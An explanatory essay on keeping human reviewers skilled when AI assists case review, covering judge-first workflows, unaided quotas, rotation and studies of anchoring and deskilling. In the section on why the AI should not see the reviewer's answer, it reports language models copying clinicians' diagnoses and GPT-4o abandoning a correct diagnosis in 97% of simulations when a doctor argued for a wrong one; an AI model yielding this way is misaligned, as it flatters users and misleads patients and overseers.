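# Judging before seeing the AI output, and handling some cases without AI: how to keep reviewers skilled

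## Why reviewers who work with AI lose practice, and three ways to restore it

In AI-assisted review, an AI system examines a case and produces an answer, a score or a marking (the AI output), and a person then decides the case and is responsible for the decision. This arrangement is common. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions radiologists who judge what an algorithm has flagged, underwriters who sign off on risks that a model has scored, and engineers at Google who approve AI-generated code, which makes up about three-quarters of the company's new code.

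Employers keep a person in the process partly because the AI is sometimes wrong or unavailable. That only helps if the person can still judge a case alone. A reviewer who sees the AI output when deciding almost every case gets little practice at this and may eventually lose the ability. Three workflow rules address the problem: reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing the AI output, handle a randomly chosen share of cases without it, or rotate through whole periods of work without it.

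### What the reviewer stops doing

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers work at Anoki, a company whose software turns product listings into 15-second video ads. To decide whether an ad is usable, a reviewer watches it, compares it with the catalogue photos and answers six questions on matters such as the product, the script and the captions. Without AI output, the reviewer has to notice a fault, such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place, and say which scene shows it and what kind of fault it is. With AI output, each suspected fault is already listed under the relevant question, with its scene, its kind and the evidence. The reviewer gives it a thumbs up to copy it into their answer or a thumbs down to reject it. The reviewer is then checking the system's claims rather than finding, locating and classifying faults.

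Reviewers marked far more scenes as faulty when they saw the AI output. On 60 ads, the majority of reviewers who saw it marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without it averaged 26%. One person reviewed the same ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the AI output and 19% without. Nobody had established which scenes were really faulty, so these figures don't show whether the AI output made reviewers more or less accurate. They do suggest that the AI, rather than the reviewers, found many of the problems marked. Reviewers seldom agreed on problems the AI had not flagged. Of 29 such product problems in scenes that several people saw, 26 were marked by only one reviewer. Reviewers still did some checking of their own, since they found most of the script problems themselves and rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation findings.

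Eye-tracking results are also mixed. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the readers' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they then searched more of the lung and took 4.9 seconds longer. (All three read with the boxes first, so some of the extra time may be due to unfamiliarity with the images.) In a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, cited by Matsumoto and colleagues, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast. The part of the work that lapses therefore probably depends on the task and the display.

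### Why the backup gets out of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After a long period of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and then have trouble telling whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own correction. People also need to use knowledge often to retrieve it efficiently, and they build it only by acting and finding out whether the action worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

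Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills their successors will never have had the chance to acquire. An office that brings in AI today usually has reviewers from that first generation, so its early results may make the arrangement look better than it is.

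*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns the final irony into a mathematical model. In it, an organisation pays for practice as long as the practice reduces errors enough to justify its cost. With a weak automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because routine practice was no longer worth its cost and the organisation had let it lapse. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. I think the result is uncomfortable for any manager who expects good intentions to be enough, because nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted.

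Arthur and colleagues (1998) studied how fast unused skills fade by pooling 189 data points from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and later took a test. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarizes their results. People tested within a day of training had lost nothing. After more than a year without use, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would put an average performer below about nine in ten of the original group. Performance dropped more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75 standard deviations), and accuracy dropped more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). Case review is cognitive work that employers judge on accuracy, so it belongs to the category with the larger loss in both comparisons.

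That does not give a rate of decay for reviewers. About half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The cognitive tasks included exercises such as memorising nonsense syllables, which is very different from reading a scan. Most importantly, Arthur and colleagues included only studies in which people did not use the skill at all during the gap, whereas a reviewer with AI output still looks at every case. A much larger update, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and found that people lose half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use. However, it covers skills with a physical component, and it lists occasional use among the factors that may alter the rate. It is well established that skills decay without use, but not how fast they decay in someone who practises half the task every day.

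### Deferring and forgetting

Three terms often run together in this literature, and they call for different responses.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees or gives on their final judgment. Researchers often measure it as the weight on advice, which is the distance a reviewer moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. A reviewer who first says 20%, sees an AI output of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Moving about halfway towards advice is generally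 sensible if the advice is honest and independent. It becomes a problem when reviewers move as far towards a wrong AI output as towards a right one.

Automation bias occurs when reviewers accept a wrong AI output, or miss what the AI missed, because they didn't check. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 7% of aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone went wrong along with the AI. One of the three radiologists in the eye-tracking study showed both forms of the bias. On 12 X-rays with a lesion but no boxes, this reader was right 8 times unaided and twice with the AI display on. On 12 clear X-rays with a false box, the number of correct readings fell from 7 to 2. With the display on, the other two readers did slightly better on the first set and got one and two fewer cases right on the second, so an average over all three would have hidden the problem.

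Telling people to be careful does not seem to prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. Access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong by design, nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know". Paying for accuracy helped people both with and without AI, but did not reduce the effect of the advice.

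Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, trace it to a change in the doctor's role from diagnosing to validating AI output, and distinguish it from trainees never acquiring the skill. They found the evidence limited and much of the writing speculative. There are some direct observations. In Polish colonoscopy clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after AI came into routine use, and pilots who rely on cockpit automation lose some of the thinking skills needed for manual flying.

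Deference can lead to deskilling. *The Capability Transfer* points out that when advice is usually right, deferring makes sense in each decision but removes the practice that builds expertise. To tell deference from deskilling, an office can have reviewers work without the AI output and compare the results with their earlier unaided work. Reviewers who merely defer will do as well as before, while those who have lost the skill will do worse. This comparison is difficult without a record of unaided performance from before the AI arrived. Reviewers who merely defer need a reason to think before looking at the AI output. Those who have lost the skill need practice with feedback, because a bad independent judgment is a weak safeguard. *AI as Teammate* (2026) likewise proposes reinstating the practice that AI displaced, a remedy it calls straightforward in principle.

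### The three rules

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes versions of all three rules in a longer list of measures for people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps).

In two-step review, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI output, and may then revise it. The usual alternative is one-step review, in which the case and the AI output appear together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend judging first to guard against anchoring on the AI output and to leave a record that someone can analyse later. Judging first also means that the reviewer does the noticing and naming in every case again, though they know that an answer is coming in a moment.

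An unaided quota sets a share or number of cases that reviewers must decide without AI output. If a computer draws those cases at random, reviewers cannot choose the easy ones, and the unaided cases resemble the aided ones closely enough to compare. An error in an unaided case might harm the patient or customer. Showing the AI output after the reviewer has signed the decision can reduce that risk, because someone can still catch the error.

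Under rotation, each reviewer works without AI for whole periods, perhaps a day or a week at a time. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between the AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task to counter both fatigue and the habit of deferring to the system. Bainbridge had earlier suggested a similar approach, with a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Rotation gives people time to get used to working without AI again, but the skill can fade before their next turn.

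### What an employer might want from them

One aim is a better decision on the case at hand. Two separate judgments help more than one because the person and the AI may make different mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing one party's judgment to the other as advice. Two-step review serves this aim most directly. An unaided quota may well work against it, since the reviewer gives up any help the AI output would have provided.

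Another aim is to keep reviewers skilled. The benefit comes months or years later, possibly on other cases, and an employer may reasonably accept somewhat worse results today in exchange. A trial that measures accuracy only while reviewers can see the AI output cannot show whether a rule keeps them skilled.

Employers may also want to know how good the reviewer and the AI each are alone, and whether the combination is better than either. Ordinary one-step review does not show this, because the recorded decision already mixes the two. Anoki's reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings, but only 46% of its product flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI output. Agarwaal and colleagues note that the reviewed ads probably contained more faults, and that they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. Having reviewers judge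 randomly chosen cases without AI would help to settle such a question, provided that someone also establishes the right answers.

### An invented office with ten reviewers

The trade-offs are easier to follow with an invented example in which ten reviewers each handle 100 cases a week, 1,000 in all.

| Way of working | Minutes per case | Reviewer hours a week, all cases | Error rate | Errors a week, all cases |
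|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step review | 4 | 67 | 5% | 50 |
| Unaided | 6 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Two-step review | 7 | 117 | not assumed | not assumed |
| AI alone | none | none | 5% | 50 |

The example assumes that AI output saves time, but it doesn't always. At Anoki, a review took a median of 4.1 minutes with the AI output and 2.9 without, partly because reviewers had to respond to every finding. The example also assumes that one-step review is no more accurate than the AI alone. This is plausible, since Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone.

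Reviewers may be changing the AI's decisions even when the error rates are equal. They might correct 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes each week and introduce 20 of their own, which would leave the total at 50. The table also leaves out weeks when the AI system is down. In such a week, the office needs 33 more hours and makes 50 more errors, provided the reviewers have kept their skill. If they have lost some of it, their error rate will be higher than the 10% in the second row.

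## How to record a reviewer's judgment before showing the AI output

The table for the invented office gives no error rate for two-step review. The rate depends on what reviewers do when their first judgment and the AI output differ, and on how the office sets up the screen, the form and the record. Radiologists and forensic scientists developed versions of this procedure before most offices had AI, and their reasons for using it still apply.

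### Two older versions

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammography in 1998. It marked suspicious spots on the images. Radiologists were instructed to read the images unaided, then switch on the marks and recheck each marked spot. They were not to dismiss a suspicious finding of their own because the software had left it unmarked. Radiologists call this using the software as a second reader. The software could catch something a radiologist had overlooked in a complete search, but it was a poor guide to where to search because it marked many harmless spots and missed some cancers.

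Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in scanned prostate biopsies, follows the same pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in September 2021, and Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The software analyses each slide in the background, but the pathologist must review the whole slide and decide on a diagnosis before switching the output on. If the pathologist has chosen "no cancer" or "defer" and the software finds a suspicious region, it prompts the pathologist to look again. A pathologist who has already found cancer doesn't need to do anything more. The instructions only describe changing a diagnosis towards cancer, so the software's role is to catch missed cancers.

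The authorisation rested on a study that recorded the unassisted reading first. Sixteen pathologists each read 527 slides, first without the software and then immediately with it. They entered their classifications in an electronic form, but the description of the procedure includes no mention of a lock on the first entry. The share of cancer slides that they called "cancer" or "defer" rose from 89.5% unassisted to 96.8% assisted. Most of the additional slides went from "no cancer" to "defer" rather than to "cancer". Because the assisted reading was also a second look at the same slide, some of the gain may have come from looking twice. A comparison group that looked twice without the software would have shown how much.

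Verrill and colleagues (2026) followed the routine use of a commercial AI system for prostate biopsies at three specialist centres in England. When pathologists used it as a second reader, they changed the first diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients. For five of those 21, the change could have affected treatment.

Forensic scientists developed linear sequential unmasking because an examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint with a suspect's clear one may begin to find the suspect's features in the smudge. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had "found" some features in the print because they had seen them in Mayfield's. Under the rule that Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, the laboratory releases information in stages. The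 examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene and documents the analysis before seeing the suspect's material. The examiner may then revise the analysis within limits, but must document any changes.

In AI-assisted review, the same logic means the reviewer sees the case file first and the AI output last. Unlike a fingerprint examiner, who needs the suspect's print to make a comparison, a reviewer can decide a case without the AI output, so an office can also withhold it altogether.

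### What the reviewer sees first

The first screen should show the case without the AI output or anything that hints at it, such as a coloured icon, a pre-filled report or a worklist sorted by AI risk score. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested two-step review with veterinary radiologists who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Their screen hid the AI's confidence scores and the red triangles beside flagged findings until the radiologist clicked a button. An office may want to keep using AI to put urgent cases at the top of the list, but then the reviewer's first judgment is only partly independent.

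Reviewers should be able to use their ordinary reference works when making their first judgment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of diagnosis with a customised version of GPT-4 in which doctors could use Google and medical databases for their first answers. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, so an office that copies this arrangement should decide whether reviewers may use those answers.

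### What the reviewer enters

At a minimum, the reviewer enters a decision. A yes or no is quick to enter and easy to compare with the AI output, but it forces an unsure reviewer to guess. The Paige study also let reviewers choose "defer for more information" and select a reason, such as needing extra stains or a colleague's opinion. This option records doubt more accurately, but if reviewers can defer without explaining why, they can easily put off thinking until the AI output appears.

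Recording a reviewer's confidence is useful because it later helps identify which disagreements deserve a closer look. One slider can record both decision and confidence, but an answer at the midpoint gives no decision. In a deepfake experiment that *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses, participants could leave the slider halfway between "deepfake" and "not a deepfake", and the researchers had to assign those answers at random. Asking for the decision in a separate yes-or-no question avoids this.

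Fields should also start blank. Fogliato and colleagues' form started every likelihood at 0% and every other answer at "no". About three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%, and nobody could tell whether the radiologists were certain or had not moved the slider.

A short written reason takes longer, but it preserves what the reviewer noticed before seeing the AI output. A reason written afterwards may just repeat the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that the record of a decision should show who supplied each estimate, which source supports each important claim, what the person challenged and why the conclusion followed. It also warns that software can enforce these requirements without improving judgment, since a complete form can hide a poor review. The paper would let the professional suspend the process when evidence is missing, rather than fill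 in fields just to complete the form.

The office must also choose between one entry for the whole case and one for each finding. Fogliato and colleagues asked for a likelihood, a yes or no, and a second-opinion flag on each of the 33 findings, or 99 fields per X-ray. Separate entries allow an exact comparison with the AI output. With a single entry, a reviewer and an AI system may both call a product video faulty because of different faults, and the record will show agreement. A sensible compromise for most offices is probably to record one decision on the case, the main reason for it, and separate entries only for findings that would change what happens next.

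### Locking the entry

The software should save the first entry as a separate record that nobody can overwrite, and only then release the AI output. The alternative is to rely on staff to follow the order, as Everett and colleagues did. They asked doctors to answer first and then paste the case and their answers into the AI system. Six of the 43 doctors did not follow the instructions on every case. For example, some pasted in the case without their answers.

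After a judgment is locked, the reviewer could still fix a typing error by adding a correction with its own time stamp before the AI output appears. Once the output has appeared, any change should count as a revision, even if the reviewer says it only fixes a slip, because nobody can check whether that is true.

The record should include the times when the reviewer opened the case, saved their first entry, saw the AI output and signed the final decision. These times show how long the reviewer worked unaided and how long they considered the output. The record should also include the output and the version of the AI system, since a later version may give a different answer on the same case.

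### Why the AI should not see the reviewer's answer

A reviewer's opinion can also anchor the AI. This can happen with a language model, because the reviewer can easily paste an opinion into the prompt along with the case. It cannot happen with software like Paige Prostate, which receives only the image.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's reasoning affects a model's diagnoses, using 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first worked from the case alone, then received the case with a doctor's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the doctor's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked from the case alone. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini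 3 Pro hardly changed. These models are older than the best ones now available, but the effect varied enough between models that an office should test the one it uses.

The trial by Everett and colleagues showed a similar pattern in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI was given the doctor's answers, its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was told to disregard them. This defeats the purpose of the second step, because the AI's agreement makes the reviewer more confident even though it may only have repeated the reviewer's mistake.

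Hiding the reviewer's reasoning from the AI can make its answers less accurate. When the doctor's reasoning was expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models in Lopez and colleagues' study included it 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of that was copying. An office can keep most of the benefit of sharing the reasoning by saving the AI's independent answer first, then asking for a second answer or a comparison that takes the reasoning into account. Only the first answer should count as a separate opinion. The same caution applies if reviewers can argue with the AI after seeing its answer, because GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis in 97% of simulations when a doctor argued for a plausible wrong one.

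### Revealing the AI output and revising

Once the first entry is saved, the AI output can appear automatically or when the reviewer clicks. Automatic display ensures that nobody skips the output, while a click lets the reviewer finish thinking first. Reviewers should be able to turn off the AI's marks on images, as they can in Paige Prostate, to see the region underneath.

A side-by-side comparison makes disagreements harder to overlook. Everett and colleagues' system produced a table showing whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each possible diagnosis, with a short critique. The comparison was missing in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first, because the system relied on the language model to produce it. Ordinary software can compare two saved entries more reliably.

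After seeing the AI output, the reviewer must keep or change the first answer. People tend to choose whatever takes less work, so requiring a reason for only one choice favours the other. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workplace for psychologists, confirming the AI's recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a short attestation, which favours the AI's recommendation. A form that asks for a reason only when reviewers change their first answer favours the first answer. A fairer rule is to require a one-sentence reason whenever the reviewer's first answer and the AI's differ, whichever one the reviewer chooses.

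### Measuring how far reviewers move

With a first estimate on record, an office can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer puts the risk of default on a loan at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50%. The reviewer has moved 20 of the 50 points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the AI estimate is 0.4.

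The formula is undefined when the reviewer's first estimate equals the AI's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A reviewer who goes from 30% to 35% after seeing an AI estimate of 32% scores 2.5. A reviewer who moves away from the AI's estimate gets a negative score. Researchers usually drop such cases or cut the scores off at 0 and 1. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.4 may describe ten reviewers who each move 40% of the way to the AI's estimate, or four who adopt it entirely and six who ignore it.

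To interpret the weight, the office has to find out the correct answers and calculate the weight separately for cases where the AI was nearly right and cases where it was badly wrong. In yes-or-no decisions, reviewers can't move partway toward the AI's answer, so the office instead measures how often they switch when the AI disagrees with them, again separately for correct and incorrect AI outputs.

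### What disagreements can gain

The invented office's reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases when they work alone, and its AI is wrong on 5%. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other, only the reviewer is wrong on 9.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.95). Only the AI is wrong on 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), and both are wrong on 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05). They therefore disagree on 14% of cases, or 140 of the office's 1,000 a week. In a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer and the AI give the same answer when both are wrong, so those five cases a week look like agreement.

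A reviewer who always sides with the AI corrects all 95 of their own mistakes but adopts all 45 of the AI's. The five errors they share bring the total to 50, the same as the AI without a reviewer. To do better, the reviewer has to recognise some of the AI's 45 mistakes without rejecting too many of its 95 correct answers. A reviewer who rejects half of the AI's mistakes but also a fifth of its good corrections ends up with about 46 or 47 errors, only slightly fewer than 50.

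People often do worse than this. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the office would make about 77 errors a week, fewer than the reviewers' 100 without AI but more than the AI's 50.

The reviewer's and the AI's errors may also be correlated. A blurred scan or a misleading document can fool both, and an AI trained on people's past decisions may have learned their mistakes. The table keeps the error rates at 10% and 5% and changes only how often both are wrong on the same case.

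| Both wrong | Only reviewer wrong | Only AI wrong | Disagree | Errors if every disagreement ends correctly | Errors if a second reviewer decides disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 9.5% | 4.5% | 14% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 8% | 3% | 11% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 4% | 6% | 1% | 7% | 4% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5.5% |

As the overlap grows, there are fewer disagreements and less to gain from them. In the last row, the AI is wrong only where the reviewer is wrong too, so even resolving every disagreement correctly would be no more accurate than using the AI alone. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean that both are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

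### Who settles a disagreement

The simplest choice is to leave the decision with the first reviewer, who knows the case and remains responsible for it. But people seldom reconsider a judgment they have just made. The veterinary radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed. When a reviewer disagrees with a high-confidence AI output on a critical finding, Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons or bringing in another radiologist.

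*Beyond AI advice* tests the second idea under the name "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie without seeing any AI output. In the paper's calculations from existing data, this method would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice. It would need a second person on between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. In the invented office, 14% of cases would need one, which would take about 14 extra hours a week at six minutes a case.

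The last column of the table assumes that this second reviewer is wrong on 10% of the disputed cases, the same rate as on ordinary ones. That is probably optimistic, since disputed cases tend to be hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. Those rates would give the office about 56 errors a week instead of 19. The tasks in the datasets were mostly harder than the office's, so the real number would probably be between the two.

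Tie-breaking works best with a strong tie-breaker. With a weak one, people did worse than if they had received the AI's advice, which is a reason to send disputed cases to senior staff. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the method with a majority vote of three people. It finds the method promising if the AI is at least about as accurate as the average person and if people's decisions are more like one another's than like the AI's.

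### Lighter variants

Recording a first judgment on every case will be too slow for some offices. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this design with two lighter ones that also aim to make people think before they accept the AI's suggestion. In the experiment, people replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Offices can also show the AI output only when it differs from the reviewer's entry.

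| Variant | When the AI output appears | Unaided judgment on record |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step review | after the first entry | every case |
| AI on request | when the reviewer asks for it | only cases where the reviewer never asks |
| Forced delay | after a fixed wait | none |
| On disagreement only | after a first entry that differs from it | every case |

Showing the AI output only on request lets reviewers decide when help is useful. Buçinca and colleagues chose this design partly because people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them. It adds almost no burden, but a reviewer can click the button on every case, which returns the office to one-step review. The cases reviewers judge without the AI are also likely to be the easy ones, so they are a poor sample of unaided work.

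In the forced delay, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The wait gives people time to form an opinion but does not require them to. On 1,000 cases a week, it would take more than eight hours of staff time without recording any first judgments.

Showing the output only on disagreement keeps the first entry and saves reviewers from reading an AI output that confirms what they have just written. In the invented office, they would take a second look at 140 cases instead of 1,000. For yes-or-no decisions, though, reviewers still learn the AI's answer in every case, because they know that no output means the AI agreed. When they do see an output, they are probably wrong, as they are in 95 of the 140 disagreements. Reviewers who work this out may start adopting the AI's answer every time, and the office will then get the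 AI's error rate despite having people review every case unaided first. Fogliato and colleagues mention the possibility of going through disagreements later. A separate session could give reviewers time to look at the case again before deciding whether to change their answer.

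## What judging first does to accuracy, reliance on the AI and time

In most experiments that vary whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's output, those who judge first follow the AI less. They are more accurate when the AI is wrong and less accurate when it is right, and the two effects have largely cancelled out. Whether they cancel in a given office depends on how often its AI is wrong, and most of the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's.

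### The first experiments, with paid volunteers online

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small jobs. In one task, 1,156 people read short profiles of 40 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to be arrested or miss a court date before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely 40 borrowers were to default on a loan. Some had no help, some saw a statistical model's prediction beside the profile, and some gave their own estimate first, then saw the prediction and answered again. Of three other groups, one saw the prediction already filled in on the form, one saw it with an explanation, and one saw it followed by the true outcome.

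Judging first produced the most accurate predictions in both tasks, but Fogliato and colleagues later described the gain as marginal. Accuracy was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.75, participants in the pretrial task averaged 0.768 and the model 0.803. About a third of the defendants were arrested or missed court, so answering 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78, more than the average participant, even though most participants had the model's help. No group adjusted its reliance on the model to how well the model performed. A similar experiment that Fogliato had run with other colleagues showed no difference between judging before and after seeing the model's output.

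Buçinca and colleagues gave the 199 participants in their meal experiment a simulated AI that correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in 75% of meals. They pooled the results from three designs (judging first, AI on request and the forced delay) and compared them with the results from two designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people in the three slower designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People without AI picked it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same, at 57% in the slower designs and 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% in the slower designs and 72% with immediate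 suggestions.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we can learn little from these results about judging first in particular. A plain wait may have worked as well. The benefit also varied between people. When a wrong suggestion was on the screen, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11% of the time in the slower designs and 2% in the others. People who enjoy it less did so 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

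### Radiologists who read X-rays of dogs

Professionals might behave differently from online participants paid a few dollars. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI output from the start, and eight made their own judgments before seeing it.

The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that line are much alike except for the triangle, so comparing them gives an estimate of the flag's effect. In one-step review, radiologists reported 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below it. In two-step review, they reported 40% and 25%. The smaller gap in two-step review suggests that the flag had less influence on radiologists who had already made their own judgment. The flag had little influence on either group for critical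 findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings in one-step review and 65% in two-step review. For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

Overall accuracy was 91% in one-step review and 90% in two-step review, against 94% for the AI alone. But a radiologist who called every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, because only about 7% of the findings were present. The "right" answer was a majority vote of other radiologists, so the most informative comparison covers findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

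| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-step review | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Two-step review | 94% correct | 66% correct |

Radiologists who judged first were therefore less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. One group had eight people and the other had eleven, so either difference could be due to chance, but the pattern matches the meal experiment.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI output. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one that it had not flagged. They could revise their answers but were not prompted to respond to each disagreement with the AI. In effect, this study compared radiologists who used the AI with radiologists who mostly worked without it.

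### A trial with 70 physicians

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues randomised 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in training, to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

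The 27 physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and the 43 who saw it second averaged 82%. Physicians using only conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The abstract puts the AI at 90%, apparently from the median of 89.5%, but 87% is the right figure to set beside the other averages.)

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore have come from going over the case again.

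The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The results are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for judging first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the AI first.

Physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. The groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference was one of several secondary results in a self-described exploratory trial, so it needs to be replicated. Still, the final diagnosis and next steps are the decisions that would affect a patient, and this result is the best evidence so far that judging first can make decisions worse.

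The physicians who judged first did use the AI output. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%), fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in the rest. Eleven of the 12 falls were of one point out of four, while more than half of the rises were of two or more. Fourteen of the 43 physicians only pasted in the required text and never discussed a case with the AI, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. The veterinary radiologists probably responded differently because they saw a confidence score and a triangle, whereas the physicians got written reasons and a critique of their own answers, and had to choose whether to keep or revise those answers.

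The physicians who judged first may have been at a disadvantage because the AI received their answers and tended to repeat their diagnoses and next steps. In a sample of cases, its recommendations included all of the physician's next steps 52% of the time when it had received them, and 24% of the time when it had not. Its advice to physicians who judged first was therefore less independent, a flaw that could account for some of the gap.

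The system used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. A more accurate AI would probably raise the scores in both groups, but physicians would also lose more accuracy each time they rejected a correct suggestion.

### How much time it adds

Physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case on average, and those who saw the AI first took 631. The difference of 57 seconds, or 9%, could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues then left out the six physicians who had not followed the instructions on every case, all in the group that judged first. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, and the difference grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds, or 15%. This second comparison better reflects how much time the procedure adds when people follow it. But it removes people from only one group of a randomised trial, and those who skip steps may also work faster in general.

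The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, whether they judged it before seeing the AI output or saw the output from the start. Fogliato and colleagues had expected judging first to be much slower. They suggest that radiologists who saw the output from the start may have spent longer weighing it. The study had only 19 participants, whose average times ranged from just over one minute per image to more than six, so it could easily have missed a one-minute slowdown from judging first.

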